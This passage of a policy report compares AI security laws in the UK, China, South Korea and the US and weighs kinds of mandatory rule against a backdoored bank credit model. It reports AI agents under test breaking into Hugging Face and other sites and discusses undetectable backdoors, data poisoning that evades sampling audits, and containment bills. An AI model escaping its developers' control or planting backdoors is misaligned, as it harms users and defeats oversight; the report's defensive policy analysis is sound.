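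Consumer law has the advantage of applying to nearly every business. A start-up that advertised its loan model as secure against manipulation without testing it could be liable, even though no AI law covers it. But cases normally begin after something has gone wrong, and they are easiest to win against companies that made promises. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a supplier to say as little as possible about security, which would leave buyers worse informed. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

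These cases also concern a developer that lost control of its own agents. It is harder to say whether a supplier acts unfairly when an outsider fools its model, because any model can be fooled and a court would have to decide how much protection was reasonable. The court might well look to the ETSI baseline or NIST's guidance, so a voluntary standard can gain some legal force.

### United Kingdom

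The UK has no general AI law, and its code of practice for AI security is voluntary. A supplier faces no penalty for ignoring the code unless a buyer has written it into a contract.

The UK's binding law is the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which cover essential services such as energy, transport, drinking water and large parts of the health service. Operators must take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures, and sector regulators can inspect them and fine them up to £17 million. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend the rules to more companies, including data centre operators.

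As made in 2018, the regulations require operators to report incidents that significantly affect the continuity of a service, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital's computers. If someone altered one X-ray to hide a collapsed lung and the patient was sent home, the hospital would not have to report it under these regulations, because the service would continue as normal. If anyone noticed the alteration, the hospital might have to report the case to the medical-device regulator.

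### China

China regulates training data more directly than any other country described here. Its Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. These companies must use lawfully obtained training data and take steps to improve its quality. If a service could influence public opinion, it also needs a security assessment, and the company must register its algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Authorities can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service, and other laws provide for fines.

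A national standard on the security of generative AI services took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but companies use it to prepare for the assessment, so ignoring it is risky. The standard is based on a February 2024 technical document that sets unusually exact tests. Before using a data source, a provider should check a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. People should then inspect at least 4,000 items chosen at random from the whole training set, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

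These figures are easier to audit than a requirement for "appropriate" security, but they do almost nothing against a backdoor. In the largest model of the 250-document experiment, about one document in 620,000 was poisoned. A random sample of 4,000 would have only about a 0.6% chance of including even one of them, and one bad item would not fail a test that tolerates 160. Inspectors might also pass a poisoned document they did see. The list of harmful content covers political material, discrimination and breaches of privacy, among other things, and a document that ends in random characters might not count as any of these.

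None of these rules would cover the X-ray scorer, because it does not generate content for the public. They also would not cover an assistant that a hospital builds only for its own staff.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, resembles the EU's AI Act in outline. It defines "high-impact" AI by listing uses such as medical devices, energy, drinking water and loan decisions. Companies that provide these systems must have a plan for managing risks, explain results as far as technically possible, protect users, keep people in charge and keep records of these measures. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must also identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and monitor for safety incidents.

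The Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate and order corrections. It can fine a company that disobeys up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, but the government said it would hold off on fines for at least the first year. The fine is too small to deter a bank, so the orders are the stronger sanction. The act does not mention poisoning, adversarial examples or prompt injection, and it sets no security test. A risk plan that ignored attackers would be poor, but the ministry would have to argue that from the act's general wording.

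### Which duties cover manipulation of AI

The table separates attacks on the model itself, such as poisoned data, adversarial examples and prompt injection, from ordinary cybersecurity.

| Rule | Who must comply | Manipulation of AI | Ordinary cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US section 524B | Medical device makers | Only through "reasonable assurance"; a draft names the attacks | Yes |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Medical device makers | Not named | Yes |
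| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle makers | Sensor tampering and malicious supplier software | Yes |
| NIS2, EU financial rules, US grid standards | Operators and financial firms | Not named | Yes |
| US defence act of 2025 | Defense Department, and suppliers through contracts | Yes, several attacks named | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Largest AI developers | Tampering with unreleased weights | Theft of unreleased weights |
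| US consumer-protection laws | Nearly all businesses | Only if the company misled people or acted unfairly | Same test |
| UK network-security regulations | Essential services | Not named | Yes |
| Chinese generative AI rules | Public generative AI services | Partly, through checks of training data | Yes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Providers of high-impact AI and the largest models | Not named | Not named |

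## Which kinds of mandatory rule could make AI systems secure by design?

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Few laws now in force name attacks on AI models, so a legislator who wants suppliers to defend against them has to decide exactly what to require. For security, the most important choice is what evidence a supplier has to produce, because some evidence is of little use in judging whether an attacker can control the system.

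### A bank that buys a credit model

In the earlier example, the bank's outside trainer might build a backdoor into its loan model and sell the secret changes that trigger it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors of this kind cannot be found by any efficient inspection of the finished model.

A little probability shows what this means for the bank. Suppose it believes that one trainer in 200 would plant such a backdoor. Write B for "the model has a backdoor". After the model passes a test, the chance of a backdoor is

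P(B | pass) = P(pass | B) × P(B) / P(pass).

If models with and without the backdoor pass equally often, P(pass | B) equals P(pass) and the two cancel. The probability that the bank's model has the backdoor therefore stays at P(B), or one in 200. The test was still worth running, because it could have exposed an inaccurate model or a crude backdoor. But a law that only required harder tests of the finished model would leave this risk unchanged.

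Other rules can reduce it. The bank's expected loss is roughly

chance of a backdoor × fraudulent loans before anyone notices × loss per loan.

With 400 fraudulent loans and a loss of €15,000 on each, the expected loss is 0.005 × 400 × €15,000 = €30,000. Rules about training and data reduce the first factor, monitoring and incident reports reduce the second, and limits on what the model may decide reduce the third. Halving all three would cut the expected loss to €3,750.

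These invented figures also suggest why a bank might do too little by itself. It would not pay €200,000 to audit the trainer to avoid an expected loss of €30,000. But if 20 banks use the same trainer, their combined expected loss is €600,000, and one shared audit could be worth the money.

### Prescribed measures

The simplest kind of rule requires everyone to take a specific measure. A law could require suppliers to sign model files, or forbid an AI agent that reads outside e-mail from making payments. Such a rule is usually cheap to follow, and almost any inspector can check compliance.

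At the bank, a signature on the model file would stop an intruder from swapping the file, but it would not stop a trainer from signing their own backdoored model. Controls on the model's inputs and outputs would help more. The bank could take each applicant's income from payroll or tax records instead of the application form, and round the requested amount to the nearest €100, which would erase any secret change in the last digits. A trainer who knew about the rounding could build a backdoor that uses larger changes, but applicants would then have to alter figures that the bank verifies. Ordinary software could also refuse any loan above a fixed multiple of verified income, whatever the model recommends.

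Measures like these work well where they remove a whole route of attack. But a supplier can comply with every item on the list and remain open to an attack its drafters did not think of.

### Performance thresholds

A threshold rule sets a required result and lets the supplier choose how to reach it. Compliance can be tested only if the rule specifies which aspect of the system's performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand, two questions that Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) raise in *Lost in Vagueness*.

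For the credit model, the rule might be that a rejected application must stay rejected when the applicant changes only the fields they control, by no more than a stated amount. An independent team with the model's weights would get two weeks to try to break this rule on a sample of rejected applications. The test would catch adversarial examples but could miss the trainer's secret changes. It would also take experts' time, and meeting the rule might make the model less accurate.

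### Required processes

Many laws require the supplier to follow a process, such as assessing risks, keeping records or controlling who can access the model. Auditors can check whether the supplier has done so in any industry without knowing much about machine learning.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) separates such controls from tests of how a system behaves, and lists ways to verify each of the Act's main requirements. All seven of its methods for human oversight are controls. Of its seven methods for technical robustness, only red teaming, in which testers try to break the system, deals directly with attacks. An auditor could therefore collect a lot of evidence about a credit model, of which only one item concerns attackers.

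A good process would require the bank to ask which of the trainer's employees can alter the model, which might lead to a better contract. The process would make an honest but careless trainer safer, but a dishonest trainer could still omit the backdoor from otherwise excellent records.

### Proof of how a model was trained

One kind of rule would cover how a model is trained instead of the finished product. The trainer would have to record the data, program, settings and random numbers so that someone else could repeat the training and compare the weights.

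This is easiest for simple models. Training a standard linear scoring model with a small penalty on large weights has exactly one best set of weights as its solution. The bank can repeat the training on its own data in minutes and should get the same weights, apart from rounding. The trainer has no random numbers to rig, and if the model has 30 inputs, the bank can also read the 30 weights and see whether a trivial change counts for too much. Banks have used such models for decades, so the main drawback is losing whatever accuracy a more complicated model would have added.

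If the bank does want a neural network, it can supply the random numbers and have an auditor repeat the training. Credit models are usually small enough for this. Repeating a large language model's training would cost about as much as the original training, and small differences in how the computers round numbers could prevent an exact match. Cryptographic proofs of training would cost even more. Trainers may also refuse to reveal methods they regard as trade secrets, or charge more to reveal them.

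Repeating the training would expose rigged random numbers and secretly altered weights, but not poisoned data. The bank should therefore supply its own loan records and keep a fingerprint of every file, so that the trainer cannot add examples. If the trainer brings outside data, provenance records at least show where to look after something goes wrong.

### Independent testing and licensing

A legislator can require an outside body to test each system before sale, so that suppliers don't judge their own systems. The body needs enough skilled staff to do this. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this staffing problem about a proposed US framework whose central rule is an evaluation by CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the system before the evaluation was finished.

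According to the same commentary, there are only about five leading developers, so the government could perhaps assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry would. That approach would not work for credit models, because there are far more of them. A regulator could instead test a random sample and examine the riskiest models more closely.

Licensing the trainer would be more useful to the bank than testing the model. A licensing authority could inspect the trainer's staff checks and access controls, and withdraw the licence after misconduct. The threat of losing all its customers might deter a company from planting a backdoor that no test would find. But licensing raises the cost of entering the market, which could leave banks with fewer trainers to choose from.

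### Incident reports and vulnerability reports

In the United States, companies largely decide how, when and what to report after an AI system escapes their control, as Fischer and Presta (2026) describe in *AI Goes Off Script*. EU law requires reporting, but the requirement has gaps. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be.

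A reporting duty would help the bank only if it covered suspicious cases as well as proven attacks. Four strange loan defaults at one bank look like bad luck. If five banks each report four such defaults, and all used the same trainer, a financial supervisor has reason to investigate. The first victims gain nothing, but the trainer's customers can stop using the model sooner.

A related rule would require companies to accept warnings from outsiders. Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers who find flaws in general-purpose AI do not report them, or tell only one of the affected developers. They blame a lack of legal protection and of any shared channel, and propose a standard report form and a centre that passes reports to every affected company. US state legislators have mostly overlooked the lack of legal protection. None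 of the ten bills examined in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* protects researchers who use AI in their security work. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, is trying to make up for this with a voluntary framework, CyberScoop reports.

### Liability

Liability lets an injured party claim compensation and leaves suppliers to work out which precautions are worth their cost. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, has written a template state law that would treat the largest AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider the developer's security protocols and testing before release. The court could also hold several companies in the supply chain jointly liable, so that any one of them might have to pay for the whole loss.

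A similar law for credit models would give a careful trainer an advantage over a careless one. But the bank would have to prove that the model had a backdoor, which may be impossible, and a small trainer might not have the €6 million that 400 bad loans would cost. A legislator could ease both problems by requiring insurance and letting courts count missing training records against the trainer. An honest trainer with good records could then defend itself by repeating the training in front of an expert.

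### Public procurement and barred uses

A government can also write security conditions into its own contracts. This needs little or no new legislation, and the buyer can refuse to pay a supplier that doesn't meet the conditions. Private banks can copy the contract terms but don't have to.

The bluntest option is to ban AI from uses where nobody can secure it. A ban on all automated lending would be excessive, since human loan officers also make mistakes and take bribes. A narrower rule could forbid automatic approval of loans above €25,000. This would limit the damage from every kind of attack on the model, including kinds not yet invented, and an inspector could check compliance from the bank's records. It would work only if the people approving the larger loans looked at the evidence themselves instead of accepting the model's score.

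### The options compared

| Kind of rule | Who can check it | Main cost | Attacks it catches or limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed measures | Any inspector | Low, but can block legitimate work | Swapped model files; damage from prompt injection | Attacks its authors did not foresee |
| Performance thresholds | Skilled testers with the weights | Expert time and some accuracy | Adversarial examples | Well-hidden backdoors |
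| Required processes | Auditors | Staff time | Break-ins through careless access control | A dishonest trainer |
| Proof of training | A buyer or auditor who can repeat it | Low for small models, very high for large ones | Rigged random numbers; altered weights | Poisoned data; adversarial examples |
| Independent testing | An outside body | Fees and delay | Adversarial examples; crude backdoors | Well-hidden backdoors |
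| Licensing of trainers | A licensing authority | Fees and less competition | Insider tampering, by deterrence | A trainer who expects never to be caught |
| Incident and vulnerability reports | A regulator | Staff time and bad publicity | Repeated attacks; known flaws | Attacks nobody notices |
| Liability | Courts | Insurance and lawsuits | Any attack the victim can prove | Harm nobody can trace |
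| Public procurement | The government buyer | Higher prices | Whatever the contract names | Systems sold only to private buyers |
| Barred uses | Any inspector | Lost benefits of AI | Every attack on the barred use | Attacks on whatever replaces the AI |

The bank would probably get the best value from verified inputs, a limit on automatic approvals, and a simple model whose training it can repeat. Together these would cost much less than licensing every trainer, and none of them depends on finding the backdoor. A hospital that buys an AI system to read scans has fewer cheap choices. It cannot replace the model with one that has only 30 readable weights, and repeating the training would require patients' scans from many other hospitals. For hospitals, a legislator would have to rely more on attack tests and limits on use.

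### What earlier mandates achieved

Rules for ordinary products offer some evidence about which approaches work. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over several hundred thousand cameras, routers and other devices, mostly by trying about 60 common factory passwords. California responded with a law, in effect since January 2020, that requires connected devices to have "reasonable" security features. A device that people can log in to from outside its local network meets this requirement if each unit has its own password or makes the user choose one. The United Kingdom went further in April 2024 by banning shared default passwords in consumer devices and requiring makers to publish a contact for vulnerability reports and state how long they will provide updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

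No published study seems to have measured whether either law reduced break-ins. Such a study would be difficult because devices sold before the laws stay in use for years, and makers that change a product for one market often change it for all, so there is no unaffected group to compare with. Some data on compliance comes from the IoT Security Foundation's surveys of device makers around the world, in which the share with a public policy for receiving vulnerability reports rose from about one in ten in 2018 to about one in three in 2024. The British law may have contributed, but the share was already rising before the law took effect, and most makers still had no policy in 2024.

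Security rules for payment cards have a longer record. Since 2004 the card companies have required shops, by contract, to follow a detailed security standard, PCI DSS. Verizon, which assesses compliance, found that 55.4% of the organisations it examined met the whole standard in 2016, 27.9% in 2019 and 43.4% in 2020. Even these figures may overstate compliance, because organisations can lapse soon after an assessment. Assessors certified the American retailer Target in September 2013, and within about three months attackers who had got in with a heating contractor's login had stolen some 40 million card numbers.

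Verizon reported that none of the breached companies it investigated over a decade fully complied with PCI DSS at the time of the breach. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it seems, because few companies fully complied at any given time and investigators look harder for failures after a theft. There is no good estimate of how many breaches the standard has prevented.

A different card rule had a clearer effect. From October 2015, US shops that could not read chip cards had to pay for most fraud with counterfeit cards. Visa reported that by March 2019 the value of such fraud had fallen by 87% at shops that had installed chip readers. Much fraud moved online, where the chip gives no protection, so total losses fell by far less. The rule still reduced counterfeit fraud because chip readers were effective against it and shops that could have installed them faced a financial penalty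 if they didn't.

Few security measures for AI are as effective as the chip in cards. Signed files and enforced limits on an agent's permissions come closest, and legislators could mandate them with some confidence. The evidence from passwords and cards gives little reason to expect a mandate to work as well against adversarial examples and hidden backdoors.

### Whether rules go out of date

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, favours legislation but warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI can change completely in the several years Congress may take to pass a law. An attack test written into a statute today could be useless before the first inspection.

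The usual answer is to put the goal in the law and the details in a standard that experts can revise. Tamponi and colleagues suggest adding a shared collection of test methods, to which companies could propose additions. Updating the collection would be quicker than amending a law, but someone would still have to decide when a new attack becomes part of the mandatory test, and suppliers would want time to prepare. Rules that limit the consequences of an attack go out of date more slowly, because a limit on automatic loans or on an agent's access to payments does not depend on how the attack works.

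### Whether paperwork replaces security

In CircleID's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act Regime*, the engineer and lawyer Anthony Rutkowski criticises the Act as a collection of unworkable mandates that apply far too widely. He wants to replace it with a simpler law that uses existing standards and practical enforcement. Target's certificate supports part of his complaint, because it shows that a company can satisfy its assessor and still be insecure.

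Documents are still necessary for tracing poisoned data or repeating a model's training. The danger is accepting a document as proof of something it cannot show. A regulator can guard against this by choosing a few suppliers at random each year and repeating their tests with its own attackers. Suppliers could not know in advance which claims the regulator would check.

### Who bears the cost

Fixed costs burden small companies most. A €100,000 audit takes 0.01% of a company's annual revenue if it earns €1 billion, and 10% if it earns €1 million. Exempting small firms would solve this, but the company that trains the bank's model may be small, and its size does not limit the harm a flaw can do. It makes more sense to scale duties to the number and value of the decisions a model makes, and to let several customers share one audit.

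The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues that firms, especially small ones, invest too little in logging and monitoring AI agents because they cannot tell how privacy and communications laws will apply to this. A precise rule on what to record could make compliance cheaper for them.

Someone who gives away an open model earns nothing from it and cannot control who uses it. A heavy legal duty could lead publishers to stop releasing open models, and outsiders would then lose the chance to inspect the weights. The law could instead make the company that builds the model into a product responsible for checking it. Larger firms could also help. A House bill from June 2026 would require AI companies to give open-source developers access to models that can find and fix vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

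### Whether disclosure helps attackers

A public report of a flaw can teach others to exploit it, so security researchers usually tell the maker first and publish when a fix is ready. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI, has adapted this custom. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, staff warn developers in advance about serious vulnerabilities. A problem counts as a vulnerability only if a specific, feasible fix exists, and most problems with a model's behaviour fall into a separate category.

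Delaying publication achieves little when an attack has no complete fix. In such cases, a law could require the details to be shared confidentially with the regulator and with organisations that use the model, so that they can add safeguards around it. The public would still need to know that the product has a weakness and how serious it is. Without these disclosure duties, secrecy mostly keeps buyers uninformed, since an attacker who found the flaw already knows about it.

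### One general law or a rule for each sector

A general law leaves fewer gaps than rules for individual sectors. For example, it would cover an office assistant that no medical or financial regulator is responsible for. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* takes this broad approach and recommends that governments require developers, hosting services, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control.

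"Secure" means something different for an AI system that reads scans than for one that assesses loan applications. Tamponi and colleagues want general standards to cover shared principles and terms, and sector standards to cover specific risks and tests. This division seems right. A financial supervisor can judge how large an automatic loan should be, and a medical regulator can judge which missed findings would endanger a patient, but neither should have to invent its own definition of data poisoning. Sector rules also need to be backed by a general duty, because otherwise a product that falls between two regulators will have no security requirement.

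### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's framework

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wants lawmakers to start with precautions that already exist. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, published in September, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) gave stronger sandboxing and monitoring as examples. They also urged legislators to close gaps in existing law and concentrate on demonstrated risks. McKinney and Python presented the EFF's framework in November 2026. They argued that basic security measures would probably have prevented that year's break-ins by AI agents under test, including those at Hugging Face and the website of Australia's healthcare system.

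Most companies know how to take such precautions, and inspectors could check them. The precautions would limit the damage when an agent obeys an injected instruction. Because the approach starts from incidents that have already happened, lawmakers have less reason to address altered scans or backdoored credit models, which have no confirmed public victims.

### House Bill 9925

The main bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), House Bill 9925, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It would apply to developers that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations. It would place further duties on "large" developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, and on "very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending.

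This bill would require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The plan would have to cover how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, and an outside auditor would check every year whether they had followed it. California's law imposes a similar duty but sets no minimum requirements, whereas under this bill a new official in the Commerce Department would set them. Developers would also have to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. Each violation could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

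Very large developers would need a licensed verifier, which would report on them at least every six months. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. This would give it a reason to be strict even though the developer is its customer. But the standard it applies requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves a lot to judgement.

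The bill therefore addresses theft of weights and tampering by intruders or staff. The plan's required topics do not include poisoned data, adversarial examples or prompt injection. The Commerce Department could raise the size thresholds but not lower them, so it could not extend the rules to smaller developers even if cheaper training made their models equally dangerous.

The FRONTIER Act went to two committees on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further step as of September. House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the act's sponsors, wants to add rules on containing models during tests. *House AI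 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a separate bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess leading developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

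That threshold drew much of the attention, but House Bill 9925 uses nearly the same one for its emergency orders. The two texts differ more in who has to act first. Under House Bill 9925, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model by order and would have to justify the order only if the developer challenged it (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Under Anthropic's draft, the government would first have to persuade a court, and evaluators would not need a licence (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Going to court first protects developers from arbitrary or political orders, but it could delay a suspension in a real emergency.

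*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than House Bill 9925. Hashim argues that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, and that passing it might prevent stronger regulation later. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft's contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The company said the part that would override state laws was not precise enough and agreed to rewrite it.

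### Amodei's plan

The following month, Amodei (2026) set out a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the development of the most advanced models.

The inside evaluators are the most relevant to hidden flaws. In an earlier essay, Amodei proposed giving them the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. Someone who can watch a model being trained might notice an employee tampering with the data, which someone inspecting only the finished model could easily miss. How much the evaluators would notice depends on whether the company lets them look at whatever they choose.

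Critics question Amodei's motives and role. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the earlier essay, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race it wants to slow. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules for its own benefit. A rule that only the richest developers can afford to follow would favour them, although the plan would also restrict Anthropic.

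Neither House Bill 9925 nor the plans from Anthropic and its chief executive would apply to the company that trains the bank's credit model. But the bill would override only state laws on catastrophic risks from the largest models, leaving states free to regulate how businesses use AI. So a state could still require its banks to verify applicants' figures, repeat the training of their credit models and limit automatic approvals.
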